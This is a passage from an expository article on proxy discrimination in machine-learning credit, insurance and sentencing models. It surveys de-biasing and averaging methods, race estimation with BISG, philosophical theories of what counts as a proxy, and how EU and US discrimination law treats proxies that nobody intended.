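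They give the example of Yahya, whom a model rates as a good credit risk. The explanation includes his age, his savings, his marital status (single), the length of his last loan and the purpose of his new one (a car). In their simplified version of a German data set, no single woman borrows for a car, so the explanation applies only to men.

This method can recognise a combination such as "northern driver". It needs facts about how features relate to A, but not the person's own value of A. The link must be certain, so the lender's three features would not count, because 1 in 65 applicants for whom all three equal 1 has A = 0. Sonna and Grastien demonstrate the method on a small example and have not yet tested it on large data sets. Tools that change only the protected attribute and observe the result, such as *ReasonX* (2026), do not account for proxies.

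### Changing how a model learns

Adversarial de-biasing trains two models together. The first predicts the target, and the second, the adversary, predicts the protected attribute A from the first model's predictions. Training adjusts the first model to predict the target accurately while making A hard for the adversary to predict. Because the adversary uses only the first model's predictions, it can detect the effect of a combination of features that nobody has identified. But an adversary that is too weak or badly trained may fail to predict A when a better one could.

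Another method includes A during training and removes its effect afterwards. Let μ(x, a) be the prediction for someone with features x if their protected attribute were a. The final prediction is

h(x) = Σₐ μ(x, a) · P(A = a)

In the lender's example, μ is 20% for the protected group and 10% for everyone else, and each group makes up half of the applicants. The final prediction is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15% for everyone. A blind model effectively uses the same formula with P(A = a | x) in place of P(A = a), so it weights the two rates by how likely each person is to belong to each group, given their features. Using the same weights for everyone removes this guess about group membership, whichever features it would have been based on.

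This makes the lender's predictions less accurate. Its blind model with three features achieved 66% of the improvement that knowing A would have brought, while predicting 15% for everyone achieves none. In that example, however, the features were useful only as proxies.

Suppose instead that people outside the protected group with high incomes default at a rate of 5%, a low income adds 10 points and membership of the group adds another 10. The groups are equal in size, and low incomes are more common in the protected group (60%) than outside it (20%). If income is the only permitted feature, the methods give these results:

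| Model | Low income | High income | Average gap between groups | Share of the blind model's accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 22.5% | 8.3% | 5.7 points | 100% |
| A averaged out | 20% | 10% | 4 points | 91% |
| Perfect adversary | 14% | 14% | 0 points | 0% |

The accuracy gain is the reduction in squared error compared with predicting 14% for everyone. Averaging keeps the 10 points that income itself contributes and removes the extra weight it gained as a proxy. A perfect adversary leaves no difference, because any prediction that varied with income would reveal something about group membership.

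#### Use in insurance

*Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) proposed averaging to remove indirect discrimination from premiums. A later paper, *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022), uses the example of an artificial health insurer. Women are 45% of its customers but 80% of its smokers, and they file more claims at some ages, so smoking is partly a proxy for sex.

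Under the example's formulas, a blind model would predict 0.56 claims for a 30-year-old smoker and 0.41 for a 30-year-old non-smoker, a difference of 36%. Averaging out sex changes these predictions to 0.47 and 0.45, a difference of about 4%. Smoking itself raises claims by only 3% to 5% at that age, so almost all of the higher price for smokers under the blind model would come from using smoking as a proxy for sex.

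An insurer may know the protected attribute of only some customers. For this case, Lindholm and colleagues train one network to predict claims for each possible value of A, and another to predict how likely each value is for each customer. They combine the two into a blind prediction, which they can compare with actual claims even for customers whose attribute is unknown. When many attributes were missing, this method was much more accurate than training only on complete records. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) addresses the related case in which privacy protections obscure the attribute.

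#### Objections to averaging

The most practical objection is that premiums may no longer cover claims. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues explain in *Insurance Pricing* (2023) that blind premiums match expected claims on average, but averaged premiums may not. In the income example, suppose group membership raises the risk only for people with low incomes. The true default rate is then 12%, but the averaged predictions imply 11%. The lender could correct the total by weighting the two groups 75 to 25 instead of equally, and Lindholm and colleagues allow such adjustments.

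Averaging also leaves some differences between groups. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) shows that a price without proxy discrimination can fail the three most popular tests of group fairness. In the income example, the remaining 4-point gap would fail a test that requires equal average predictions. Whether this counts against the method depends on whether people should be disadvantaged by a difference in income that may itself result from discrimination.

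The method can also fail when suitable data are lacking. In the pool of 400 applicants, no member of the majority is a northern driver. A model has no records of how often such a person would default, so μ(northern driver, majority) is a guess. The method is therefore least reliable when a combination is a perfect proxy. Small groups cause a milder version of this problem. Lindholm and colleagues note that their definition takes the statistical model as given and does not cover errors that arise because a group is underrepresented.

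Their causal justification for averaging also holds only if A, the features and claims are related in particular ways, which an insurer may be unable to verify. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes an alternative that keeps the insurer's pricing principle but changes the probabilities used in it. This method can handle several protected attributes.

### When the protected attribute is missing

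American lenders generally may not collect race for loans other than mortgages, so they often estimate it. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines a person's surname s with their area g. The probability that they belong to racial group r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) · P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) · P(g | r′)

where the sum covers all the groups r′. Suppose 30% of people with a certain surname belong to a group, and its members are three times as likely as other people to live in a certain area. The odds for someone with that surname in that area are 3/7 × 3, or 9 to 7, which is a probability of 56%.

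Errors in these estimates usually make groups look more alike. Suppose a lender refuses 30% of a group and 10% of everyone else. If 80% of the people labelled as members are members, and 5% of those labelled as non-members are too, the refusal rates under the labels are 26% and 11%, a gap of 15 points instead of the true 20. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, show that a regression using estimated race mixes groups in the same way, even when most labels are correct.

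Errors in estimated race can also make a disparity look larger than it is. Xin and colleagues linked North Carolina voters' self-reported race to average car insurance premiums in their areas. The errors varied with an area's racial make-up and economic conditions, and were still related to premiums after controlling for other variables, so some estimated disparities were too small and others too large.

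*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a model can be fair towards people's most likely group and still be unfair towards their actual group. Suppose a group makes up 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% of four neighbourhoods of 100 people each. An auditor labels everyone in the first two as members and everyone else as non-members. If a lender refuses everyone in the first and third neighbourhoods, the auditor finds that it refused half of each labelled group. But it refused 130 of the 200 actual members (65%) and 70 of the 200 actual non-members (35%).

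The auditor could avoid this mistake by weighting each person by the group's share of their neighbourhood, so that someone in the first neighbourhood counts as 90% of a member. This works here because the refusals depend only on neighbourhood. *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* develops the idea for training fair models. Its stand-ins for group membership need not identify individuals well, but they must be right on average among the people each candidate model would misjudge.

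*Now You See Me Now You Don't* lowers the threshold in its test to correct for using estimated group membership. If an estimator gives group members an average probability of 0.9 and non-members 0.1, a range in which 95% of people are members will appear to have 86%, so a 95% threshold becomes 86%. The correction fails if the estimator relied on the feature being tested. For example, a lender that estimated race from addresses could not use the correction to test postcodes.

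### Testing again later

An auditor can repeat these tests at several checkpoints during training and at intervals after deployment. The tests do not reduce accuracy, but acting on them may, as early stopping would have in the Apple study. The checkpoint chosen for deployment needs its own test even if all the earlier ones passed.

After deployment, the required strength of evidence, B, strongly affects when the feature test flags a proxy. In the earlier example of a changing postcode, the protected group's share of residents rose from 20% to 60%, and the lender's refusal rate for the group rose from 10% to 30%. By then, living in the postcode was six times as common among members of the group as among others. The test would flag the postcode when the group's share reached 43% with B = 3, but not until it reached 83% with B = 19.

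Monitoring refusal rates would reveal the change more directly, but it requires enough applicants from the group. A year of applications would include about 200 of them, enough to distinguish a refusal rate of 10% from one of 30%, but a month would include only about 17, so chance could easily hide the difference. Testing more often also produces more false alarms. If each monthly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%.

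A test that uses estimated race can miss a proxy that emerges when an area's population changes. BISG estimates race partly from published figures about who lives in each area. If a group moves into a postcode after those figures were collected, BISG will underestimate how many residents belong to the group. Surnames may reveal some of the change, but the test will probably find the new proxy late or not at all.

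Averaging out A can prevent some late proxies from forming when a lender retrains its model. In the postcode example, a blind regression gave the postcode a weight of 4.4 points after the group moved in. A regression that includes A would still give the postcode no weight, because where people lived made no difference within either group. Averaging over A would then produce a prediction of 12% for everyone. The method requires new data on A, and it does not fix a fixed rule that already refuses everyone from the postcode.

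### When removal does harm

A feature can reveal group membership and also help predict the target. In the glaucoma study, removing the visible signs of age from a model's data might also have removed signs of the disease. Removing a proxy can therefore reduce accuracy for everyone, including the people the removal was meant to protect.

Removing a proxy may even hurt the protected group more than others. Suppose 100 recent immigrants without a local credit history apply for loans, and the lender refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 10%. Half of the applicants regularly send money to relatives abroad, and 6% of them default, compared with 18% of the rest. The transfers are a strong proxy for being an immigrant, but they also let the lender identify and approve 50 reliable applicants. If the lender deletes this feature, it estimates a 12% risk for all 100 applicants and refuses them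 all.

In Davies and Douglas's reoffending example, deleting the data on family ties would do similar harm, because those ties lowered the predicted risk for a racial group.

Sonna and Grastien argue that fairness may sometimes require a decision to depend on a protected attribute or a proxy for it, because the same ability or reliability can appear differently in different groups. Yahya's explanation applied only to men, but they found a corresponding one for women with the same age, savings and loan length who were not single. The model rated these women as good credit risks too, so they consider Yahya's decision fair despite the proxy. Their conclusion depends on accepting that being single and borrowing for a car indicates the same reliability in a man as not being single does in a woman. The method assumes this correspondence, so somebody has to justify it before using the explanation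 to judge whether the model was fair.

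## Which correlated variables count as proxies, and is an unforeseen one wrong to use?

How strongly a feature correlates with a protected attribute does not show whether the correlation matters. Almost everything recorded about a person correlates at least slightly with race or sex, and some strong correlations are harmless. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, gives the example of a test for the gene variant that causes sickle-cell anaemia. The variant is more common in some racial groups than in others, so the result correlates with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict the disease is not using it as a stand-in for race.

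The strength of a correlation also depends on the population measured. Tschantz imagines a feature that is unrelated to a protected attribute worldwide and in Georgia, but strongly related to it in the United States and in Atlanta. If a company sells a hiring program worldwide but most of its users are in Atlanta, it is unclear which correlation should count. For almost any feature, an auditor who searches enough subgroups will probably find one where the feature correlates with race. Tschantz calls this "proxy fishing".

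A theory of proxies therefore has to distinguish proxies from other correlated variables. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, tests several theories on two cases. In the first, taken from Prince and Schwarcz, a life insurer is legally barred from using genetic information, but its model uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease. In the second, a bank's model has no data on race but uses postcodes to predict repayment, so the bank rejects Black and Latino applicants disproportionately often. Hellman calls this unintentional redlining. Both features seem to be proxies, but most of the theories exclude at least one of them.

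### Why the feature predicts

Under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, as Hellman summarizes it, P is a proxy for A if P predicts the target only because it correlates with A. The omitted-variable test described earlier can check this. If the insurer knew who had the mutation, membership of the support group would presumably add no predictive power, so membership is a proxy for the mutation. The sickle-cell test would still predict the disease in a model that included race, so it isn't a proxy for race.

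The postcode is not a proxy by this definition either. It reflects wealth and income as well as race, so it would still predict repayment within each racial group. Hellman uses the case to show the definition's limits, since the postcode is plausibly a proxy.

Prince and Schwarcz's wording is sometimes less strict. In a sentence that Tschantz quotes, they require the usefulness of a practice to derive "at least in part" from its unequal effect on the protected group. Suppose the bank's regression adds 8 points to the predicted risk of people in a postcode, but only 6 once it includes race. The postcode is then a proxy on the looser reading, because 2 of the 8 points came from race, but not on the strict one. The looser reading gives the expected answer about redlining, but it also brings back much of the original problem, since few weights in a large model would stay exactly the same if race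 were added.

Tschantz points out that if two features always have the same value, ridge regression, a common method, splits the weight equally between them. An auditor who added the second feature to a model containing only the first would see the first lose weight and conclude that it was a proxy for the second. Starting with the second feature would lead to the opposite conclusion. The auditor needs knowledge of the subject to tell which feature is the proxy.

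### What the protected attribute causes

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, define proxies using a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A proxy is a variable that the protected attribute A influences, directly or through other variables, and that "we choose to label as a proxy". They intend the label for observable features, such as a person's name or the language they speak at home, that correlate with A and that the labeller thinks should not affect the prediction.

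A model does not discriminate through the proxy P if its predictions would have the same distribution whatever value somebody gave P:

Pr(Ŷ | do(P = p)) = Pr(Ŷ | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′

The word "do" means that somebody sets the value instead of observing it. This is one reason to separate the proxy from the attribute, since an experimenter can easily change the name on an application but can't change the applicant's race.

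The definition sometimes requires a model to have the proxy as an input. Suppose an applicant's interview score X depends partly on P, so that

X = αA + βP + other causes

and the model's prediction is Ŷ = λ₁P + λ₂X. Raising P by 1 changes the prediction by λ₁ + λ₂β. For this to be zero, λ₁ must equal −λ₂β, which gives

Ŷ = λ₂(X − βP)

If interviewers take 3 points off for a foreign-sounding name, β is −3 and the model adds the 3 points back, which it could not do without the name as an input. The correction removes only the name's influence. Any other influence, α, of A on the interview score remains, because Kilbertus and colleagues allow influences that do not pass through something labelled as a proxy.

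They also describe the reverse approach, which treats every influence of A as suspect unless it passes through a "resolving variable", a variable whose dependence on A people accept. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. After adjusting for department, women's rate was slightly higher. Department choice is a resolving variable for someone who accepts it as the applicant's own, but perhaps not for someone who thinks the university steered women towards crowded departments.

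Data cannot settle such a disagreement, because two different causal graphs can produce the same data. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion based only on how A, the features, the target and the predictions vary together can show in general whether A influences a prediction through an unacceptable route.

Both of Hellman's cases can satisfy the causal definition. Genes influence who joins the support group, and race influences where people live, through landlords' prejudice or through income. But these features become proxies only if somebody labels them proxies, so the definition leaves open much of the question a theory of proxies should answer.

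It also excludes some obvious stand-ins. Chockler and Halpern (2021) observe that parents' religion is a good proxy for a person's own religion, although the person's religion does not cause it. Tschantz describes an employer who wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs and asks applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health causes both the willingness and the low costs. Chockler and Halpern's solution is to treat all the causes of a protected attribute as protected too. That works for religion, but if ancestry is among the causes of race, ancestry would also be protected, and the sickle-cell test would be suspect again.

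### A history of discrimination

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson uses the term "hard proxy problem" for the question of what makes a feature a proxy, to distinguish it from the practical problem of keeping proxies out of a model. As Hellman quotes her, Johnson answers that a feature is a proxy when it picks out the people it does through a "causal-explanatory chain that is initiated by acts of discrimination" against the protected group.

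This fits redlining well, because housing discrimination helps explain who lives in which postcode. It does not fit the support group, because people with a genetic disease and their families would probably seek each other's company even in a society that had never discriminated against them.

Johnson's theory does not require a current correlation, so it has unusual implications for proxies that change over time. Suppose banks once refused to lend in a mostly Black district, and house prices there never recovered. The population later became as mixed as the rest of the city, but residents still default more often because they have less property to borrow against. The postcode no longer correlates with race, yet on Johnson's theory it could still be a proxy for it. In the earlier example, where a group moved into F-67075 as rents rose elsewhere, the postcode would become a proxy only if discrimination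 helped to explain the move.

Hellman objects to Johnson's evidence for the theory. Johnson wants to describe what proxies are, not to judge them, but uses the feeling that a case is morally dubious as evidence that it contains a proxy. That feeling may instead reflect a belief that the feature should receive the same scrutiny as race. Johnson accepts that this evidence is fallible, but says it is useful because people's intuitions are strongest in such cases.

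### What somebody intended

In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the US Supreme Court considered a law that gave military veterans a lifetime preference for state civil-service jobs. The armed forces excluded women from most positions, and 97.7% of veterans were men. The Court held that the preference would amount to sex discrimination only if the legislature had adopted it "because of" its effect on women, not merely "in spite of" it. Applied to proxies, this test means that a feature is a proxy only if somebody chose it for its correlation with the protected attribute.

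Neither of Hellman's cases then contains a proxy, because nobody at the insurer or the bank chose the feature for that reason. An emergent proxy could never count, since by definition nobody put it in. The theories give these answers:

| What makes a feature a proxy | Support group | Redlining | Hundreds of features with no everyday meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| It correlates with A | Proxy | Proxy | Proxy, if together they reveal A |
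| It predicts only because it tracks A | Proxy | Not a proxy | Depends on how somebody divides up the model |
| A influences it and somebody labels it | Proxy, if labelled | Proxy, if labelled | Hard to apply |
| Past discrimination explains whom it picks out | Not a proxy | Proxy | Depends on the history of many features |
| Somebody chose it to select by A | Not a proxy | Not a proxy | Not a proxy |

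### Combinations without a name

The last column matters most for emergent proxies. A model may combine 300 purchases, clicks and locations into a weighted sum that correlates with ethnicity but that no one would recognise as a characteristic of a person.

An auditor can apply Prince and Schwarcz's test to such a sum by adding ethnicity to the model and checking whether the sum still predicts the outcome. The difficulty is deciding which sum to test. Suppose half of the 300 features together predict default only because they track ethnicity, and the other half track income. On the strict reading, the sum of the first half is a proxy, but the sum of all 300 is not. Yeom and colleagues' search of linear models showed that a model can be divided up in many ways, and the model itself provides no basis for choosing among them.

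The causal definition has a similar problem. It is fairly clear what it means to set a person's name to a different value, but a weighted sum could be set to 10 by changing either the person's purchases or their address, and the two changes might affect other features differently. Applying Johnson's theory would require tracing the history of each feature. Segregation might explain some of the locations and fashion some of the purchases, and it is not obvious how much of the sum would have to originate in discrimination.

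### Treating a proxy like the attribute

Hellman thinks each theory describes one way people use the word "proxy", and she sees no basis for calling one of them correct. She thinks people mostly care about what to do about the feature. On her view, calling P a proxy for A means that we should judge a decision based on P as if it were based on A. That doesn't make every use of P wrong, but if A is race or sex, using P requires the same strong justification as using A.

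Hellman's approach has the advantage of avoiding some arguments about what race or disability is. Suppose an employer refuses to hire anyone who uses a wheelchair. The employer would need the same justification whether using a wheelchair is a proxy for disability or part of what disability is. The approach also makes it less urgent to settle whether, as the philosopher Lily Hu argues, some supposed correlates of race are part of what being Black socially consists in.

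Hellman compares proxies in discrimination with proxies in voting. If Sarah cannot attend her club's meeting, she can sign a form that lets Paul vote for her. Paul is her proxy because she chose him, whether or not he resembles her. If the rules instead let the club's president pick anyone to vote in Sarah's place, this person may be her proxy under the rules, but we should not treat the vote as hers, because the point of voting is that people decide for themselves. What should count as a proxy therefore depends on the purpose of the practice, and Hellman thinks a theory of proxies in discrimination must first answer two questions.

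One question is what it means to treat somebody worse because of their race. Hellman describes an employer, Jack, who sincerely rejects race as a reason but unconsciously sees a Black applicant as less qualified. Jack discriminates by race if discrimination depends on what causes the decision, but not if it depends on the reasons people act on. On the reasons view, a machine-learning model will almost never use a proxy, because the model has no reasons of its own and the people who built it rarely intend to select by race. On the causal view, all the theories that Hellman considers remain possible.

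The other question is why race and sex have protection at all. Hellman's own answer is that treating people differently by race or sex is especially likely to demean them. She also takes the causal view of discrimination, so for her a feature deserves the same treatment as A if A is among its causes and using it expresses much the same thing as using A. She applies this to three cases:

- A model marks down graduates of Wellesley College, as Amazon's recruiting tool reportedly did with two women's colleges. People know Wellesley as a women's college, so excluding its graduates expresses much the same thing as excluding women. Attendance is a proxy for sex.
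- A university favours applicants whose parents did not attend college, in order to admit more Black and Latino students. This preference is much less likely to demean anyone than a preference based on race, so it is not a proxy for race in her sense, even though the university chose it for its correlation with race.
- A bank redlines unintentionally. A postcode is very different from race, but people associate refusing loans by postcode with a racist history. Hellman considers this a plausible proxy, though a closer case than Wellesley.

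European courts ask a narrower question, whether a feature is inextricably linked to the protected attribute.

Hellman does not apply her view to a sum of 300 features. Her view seems to imply that such a sum would not be a proxy, because refusing somebody a loan because of an unfamiliar number expresses nothing about race to people who don't know what the number tracks. That implication is uncomfortable if the sum tracks race perfectly, since the bank would then make the same decisions as if it had used race. One could reply that the meaning of using the number could change once people learned what it tracked.

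### Is a perfect proxy as bad as using race?

Davies and Douglas make an argument of this kind about criminal sentencing, where a prediction that an offender is likely to reoffend can lead to a longer sentence. They compare a tool that uses race explicitly, a tool that has no data on race but contains a perfect proxy for it, and an older tool with an imperfect proxy. How the second compares with the others depends on what makes discrimination wrong.

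#### Procedural unfairness

Discrimination may be wrong because it treats people differently for reasons beyond their control. By that standard, all three tools are unfair, since even tools that don't use race usually use factors such as age or whether an offender's parents committed crimes. Davies and Douglas see no reason to expect a perfect proxy to rely on such factors more than an imperfect one does.

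Discrimination may instead be wrong because it fails to treat people as individuals, since race is a crude predictor that ignores relevant differences between them. This objection applies most strongly to the older tool, because a machine-learning tool with far more data can make finer distinctions, whether or not the data include race. Neither version of the procedural explanation shows that a perfect proxy is worse than an imperfect one, or better than race itself.

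#### Bad outcomes

A perfect proxy for race produces the same predictions as the explicit use of race, so any harm that depends only on who receives which sentence is also the same. For example, if past oppression left members of a racial group with stronger incentives to commit crimes, giving them longer sentences adds to the damage of that oppression whether or not the tool uses race explicitly.

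Replacing an imperfect proxy with a perfect one would reduce the difference between groups if the older tool exaggerated it, as in the earlier example of family ties and poverty, and increase the difference if the older tool understated it. On some theories of justice, a larger difference is worse when the losses fall on people who are already worse off.

Other harms depend on what people believe. If people don't know that a tool tracks race, offenders may feel less humiliated and the public may be less likely to associate a group with crime. A hidden proxy might therefore do less harm than open racial profiling. Davies and Douglas don't consider this much of a defence, since many people think a democratic state should let the public scrutinise how it treats citizens. A state that kept the proxy secret could be acting more wrongly overall.

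#### Disrespect

Some philosophers think discrimination is wrong because it reflects hatred, contempt or indifference. This view does not clearly distinguish the three tools. An official who wants to harm a racial group might prefer a proxy because it hides the motive.

Others think the disrespect lies in an action's social meaning, which does not depend on what any particular person is thinking. A customer who hands over money and leaves with some chocolate has bought it, whatever she believes she was doing. Similarly, an act can express contempt for a group even though the person who performs it feels none.

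Davies and Douglas illustrate this with two imaginary towns. The residents of Springfield hate everyone from Shelbyville simply for being from there. The two populations never meet, so nobody knows that everyone in Springfield is white and everyone in Shelbyville is Black. Then Bart, a Springfielder, visits Shelbyville and discovers this. He also learns that racism and poverty drove Springfield's Black residents out several generations earlier, and that they founded Shelbyville. The news spreads through Springfield, and its residents go on hating people from Shelbyville as before.

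Before Bart's visit, a Springfielder who said "I want nothing to do with anyone from Shelbyville" was unpleasant but probably wasn't expressing racial contempt. Davies and Douglas think that anyone who says the same words after the visit does express it, even if they are one of the few who haven't heard the news. By analogy, once people widely know that a sentencing tool contains a perfect proxy for an oppressed racial group, continuing to use it could be as disrespectful as using race.

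They add the conditions that the people who use the tool make no effort to reduce its racial effects and that members of the group reasonably see its use as a sign of indifference to past injustice. These conditions matter because the analogy is loose. Springfielders already hated Shelbyville, and Bart's news changed whom that hatred was about. A court that uses a sentencing tool may not hate anyone, in which case any disrespect has to come from its indifference.

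The example also suggests why a perfect correlation could matter. If Springfield were 55% white and Shelbyville 55% Black, hostility between the towns would be less clearly racial. But Davies and Douglas do not claim that imperfect proxies are always harmless. They cite the philosopher Adam Hosein's example of someone who refuses to befriend people from Brixton, a district of London. The refusal plausibly expresses disrespect for Black people, although Brixton's population is far from entirely Black.

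If this argument is right, withholding race from a tool that will learn a perfect proxy for it may not make using the tool any less wrong. The argument also weakens the objection that using race to correct a model is direct discrimination. Even if it is, leaving the model uncorrected may be about as wrong.

### Does ignorance excuse?

A bank that uses an emergent proxy can say that nobody foresaw it. Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole considered a similar defence in 1997, in passages that Tschantz quotes. They compare a school that adopts a policy knowing that it works because of a correlation with race to a school that adopts an approach without knowing that it works for the same reason. They are confident that the second school is not acting out of bias, and since nobody is aware of the link, its approach cannot reinforce prejudice either.

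Alexander and Cole are still uneasy about "placing a premium on ignorance", and they think the difference between the schools almost disappears once the second learns why its approach works. But because they are unsure whether the first school's policy is wrong, they leave open that the second school's approach might remain acceptable.

The epidemiologist Daniel Westreich and the law professor James Grimmelmann argue that excusing employers for what they don't know about their models would give them a reason not to examine those models closely.

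A bank that trains a model on thousands of features usually cannot predict which combination will become a proxy for ethnicity. But if default rates differ between ethnic groups, the bank has good reason to expect that some combination will. It may be excused for not foreseeing the particular proxy, even if it can't be excused for failing to test for one. If a proxy forms after launch, the bank may not be at fault at first, but its excuse weakens the longer it goes without testing.

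Theories of discrimination disagree about what changes when someone discovers a proxy. Under the *Feeney* standard, knowing that a decision affects one group more does not by itself make the decision discriminatory. The Massachusetts legislature presumably knew that most veterans were men, but that did not make its law sex discrimination. A bank that discovers a proxy and keeps it because it predicts well is acting in spite of the effect on the group, not because of it. Under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, the feature was already a proxy before the bank discovered it. They are concerned mainly with the outcomes that the law tries to prevent, and those outcomes occur whether or not anybody knows the cause.

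On Davies and Douglas's account, discovering the proxy matters mostly once the discovery is public. If only the bank's auditors know about the proxy, the social meaning of using it may not have changed. That would give the bank a reason to keep quiet, so social meaning cannot be the only thing that makes the proxy objectionable. By continuing to use the proxy after the audit, the bank may also show indifference to the people it refuses, even if they never find out.

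### Judging the effects instead

Some philosophers think the morality of using an algorithm depends mainly on what it does to people, in which case it matters less whether a feature meets the definition of a proxy. Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, start from theories of racism as a social hierarchy that people can sustain without meaning to. They propose that an algorithm is racially discriminatory if its use harms marginalised people in ways that add to racial inequality, even if nobody intended the harm and the algorithm passes statistical tests of fairness.

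For instance, a hiring model might predict promotion equally well for Black and white applicants. If the company promotes fewer Black employees because of racism, an accurate model will recommend fewer Black applicants. Kassam and Marino would count the model's contribution to that inequality against it, even if its error rates are the same for both groups.

Kassam and Marino also accept that groups may need different treatment. The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues that wrongful or excessive imprisonment harms Black communities in the United States more than white ones, so for some crimes a court should require a higher predicted risk before treating a Black suspect as dangerous. Kassam and Marino think their approach would justify this higher threshold, even though it uses race openly. Someone who objects mainly to using race, directly or by proxy, would reject it.

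In *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, Thomsen argues that indirect discrimination by an algorithm is morally bad when and because it causes harm. A correlation is not bad in itself. A program that uses height to predict basketball skill will tend to score men higher than women, but this alone gives nobody a reason to complain. Thomsen also argues that unequal rates of selection, accuracy or types of error are not bad in themselves, because an algorithm can achieve equality by levelling down. Suppose a medical program misdiagnoses 5% of one group and 10% of another. Its makers could equalise these rates by misdiagnosing more of the first group, which would help nobody.

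One objection to Thomsen's view is that some algorithms only move harm from one person to another. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, and its model charges 10 members of the support group an extra $500 each. If the insurer stopped using membership, it could recover the same $5,000 by charging every customer $5 more. Thomsen replies that people and groups differ in how vulnerable they are, so how a cost is divided affects how much harm it does. A $500 increase may be a serious problem for someone who expects to become ill, while hardly anyone would notice $5.

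The model could also cause harm beyond the premiums. Kassam and Marino report Prince and Schwarcz's concern that people will avoid joining groups or taking part in activities if doing so might count against them. Someone with a frightening new diagnosis might stay away from the support group for fear of a higher premium. This would be a harm even under the theories that do not count membership as a proxy.

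An investigator who focuses on effects also does not have to decide what to do about a sum of 300 features, and can ask whom the decisions harm without naming the sum or explaining its history. Thomsen does not limit discrimination to particular groups, so the people harmed need not share a characteristic that anyone recognises. Kassam and Marino's test is narrower because it concerns only racial hierarchy.

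Both approaches can also justify using a strong proxy. In the earlier example of 100 recent immigrants, records of money sent abroad let the lender approve 50 people it would otherwise have refused. If the feature is judged by its effects on those applicants, the lender should keep it. But judging the lender's whole model this way would require estimating what happens to the people it refuses and what would have happened to them under a different rule. Lenders' records rarely contain either.

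## How does discrimination law treat a proxy that nobody intended?

An applicant in the European Union can win a direct discrimination case without showing that anyone meant to treat her worse. US law generally requires proof of intent for such a claim, so American cases about unintended proxies rely almost entirely on disparate impact law, which federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing since 2025.

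### Direct discrimination without intent

In 1990 the European Court of Justice ruled on the case of Elisabeth Dekker, who had applied to be an instructor at a Dutch training centre for young adults. The selection committee thought she was the best candidate, but the centre turned her down because she was pregnant and its insurer would not reimburse the pay it would owe her during her absence. The centre had no apparent wish to keep women out, but the Court held that rejecting her was direct discrimination because only women can be turned down for being pregnant. Dekker did not have to prove that the centre was at fault.

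Lawyers describe pregnancy as "inextricably linked" to sex. Weerts and colleagues base their account of unlawful proxies on this idea because the other kind of direct discrimination, in which a protected attribute consciously or unconsciously influences someone's thinking, is hard to apply to a machine. Judges have decided such cases intuitively, on the facts, without setting out a test that an engineer could run on a model.

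Courts have been inconsistent about how close an inextricable link must be. British judges require exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected attribute. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a council let people of pensionable age swim for free. Women reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so between those ages only men had to pay. The correspondence was exact even though the policy treated men of other ages the same as women of their age.

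The European Court of Justice has accepted looser links between a proxy and a protected trait. In *WABE* (2021), it decided that an employer's ban on all visible signs of religious, philosophical or political belief was not direct discrimination, but that a ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be, because some religions require a head covering. That link is inexact, since the second ban would also apply to someone wearing a very large political badge.

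Weerts and colleagues think one question explains most of these rulings: would the person have avoided the disadvantage but for the protected attribute? Mr James, for example, would have swum for free but for his sex. They infer that direct discrimination requires a deterministic link between the criterion and the attribute, while a probabilistic link is enough for indirect discrimination. No court has stated this rule, and they acknowledge that the "but for" question simplifies the case law.

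### Proving capacity and use

Weerts and colleagues turn the law into two tests, one for proxy capacity and one for proxy use. The capacity test requires a claimant to show an inextricable link between the proxy and the protected characteristic, though the link may hold for only one group or part of a group. In a country without same-sex marriage, a credit model that favours married people would discriminate directly against same-sex couples, even though many heterosexual people are unmarried too.

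A strong statistical association alone is not enough. In the Adult census data, "husband" almost certainly passes the test because the word is defined by sex. Being born in Laos probably fails, although everyone in the data from Laos belongs to one racial category. The sample is small, and there is no reason to think these people would have been born elsewhere if their race were different. The European Court of Justice took a similar view in *Jyske Finans* (2017), where a Danish lender had demanded extra identification from a customer born in Bosnia. It held that country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin.

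The use test requires the proxy to have had a significant influence on the decision, though it need not be the main cause. Weerts and colleagues imagine a woman who works at a women-only gym and steals from a bag in the changing room. She could enter the room only because she is a woman, but her employer dismisses her for the theft, so she has no discrimination claim. If a model made the decision, an investigator can change the suspected proxy in the claimant's application and see whether the decision changes.

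This experiment is much harder when the proxy is a combination of features. To find out whether a model uses skin colour in photographs, an investigator would need pairs of pictures that differ only in skin colour. The usual tool is a map of the pixels to which the prediction is most sensitive. Such a map may show that the face matters, but not whether skin colour does.

If a claimant passes both tests, the company generally cannot defend the proxy by showing that it predicts well. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court ruled against using sex to set insurance premiums, even though sex helps predict claims. Age is the main exception, since EU employment law allows employers to justify some direct age discrimination.

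### Why most emergent proxies fall under indirect discrimination

A combination of features can in principle satisfy the test for direct discrimination. Weerts and colleagues think the rule about the former boys' school would satisfy it, because anyone above a certain age who attended the school must be a man. They add that it is not yet clear how complicated a combination the courts will accept.

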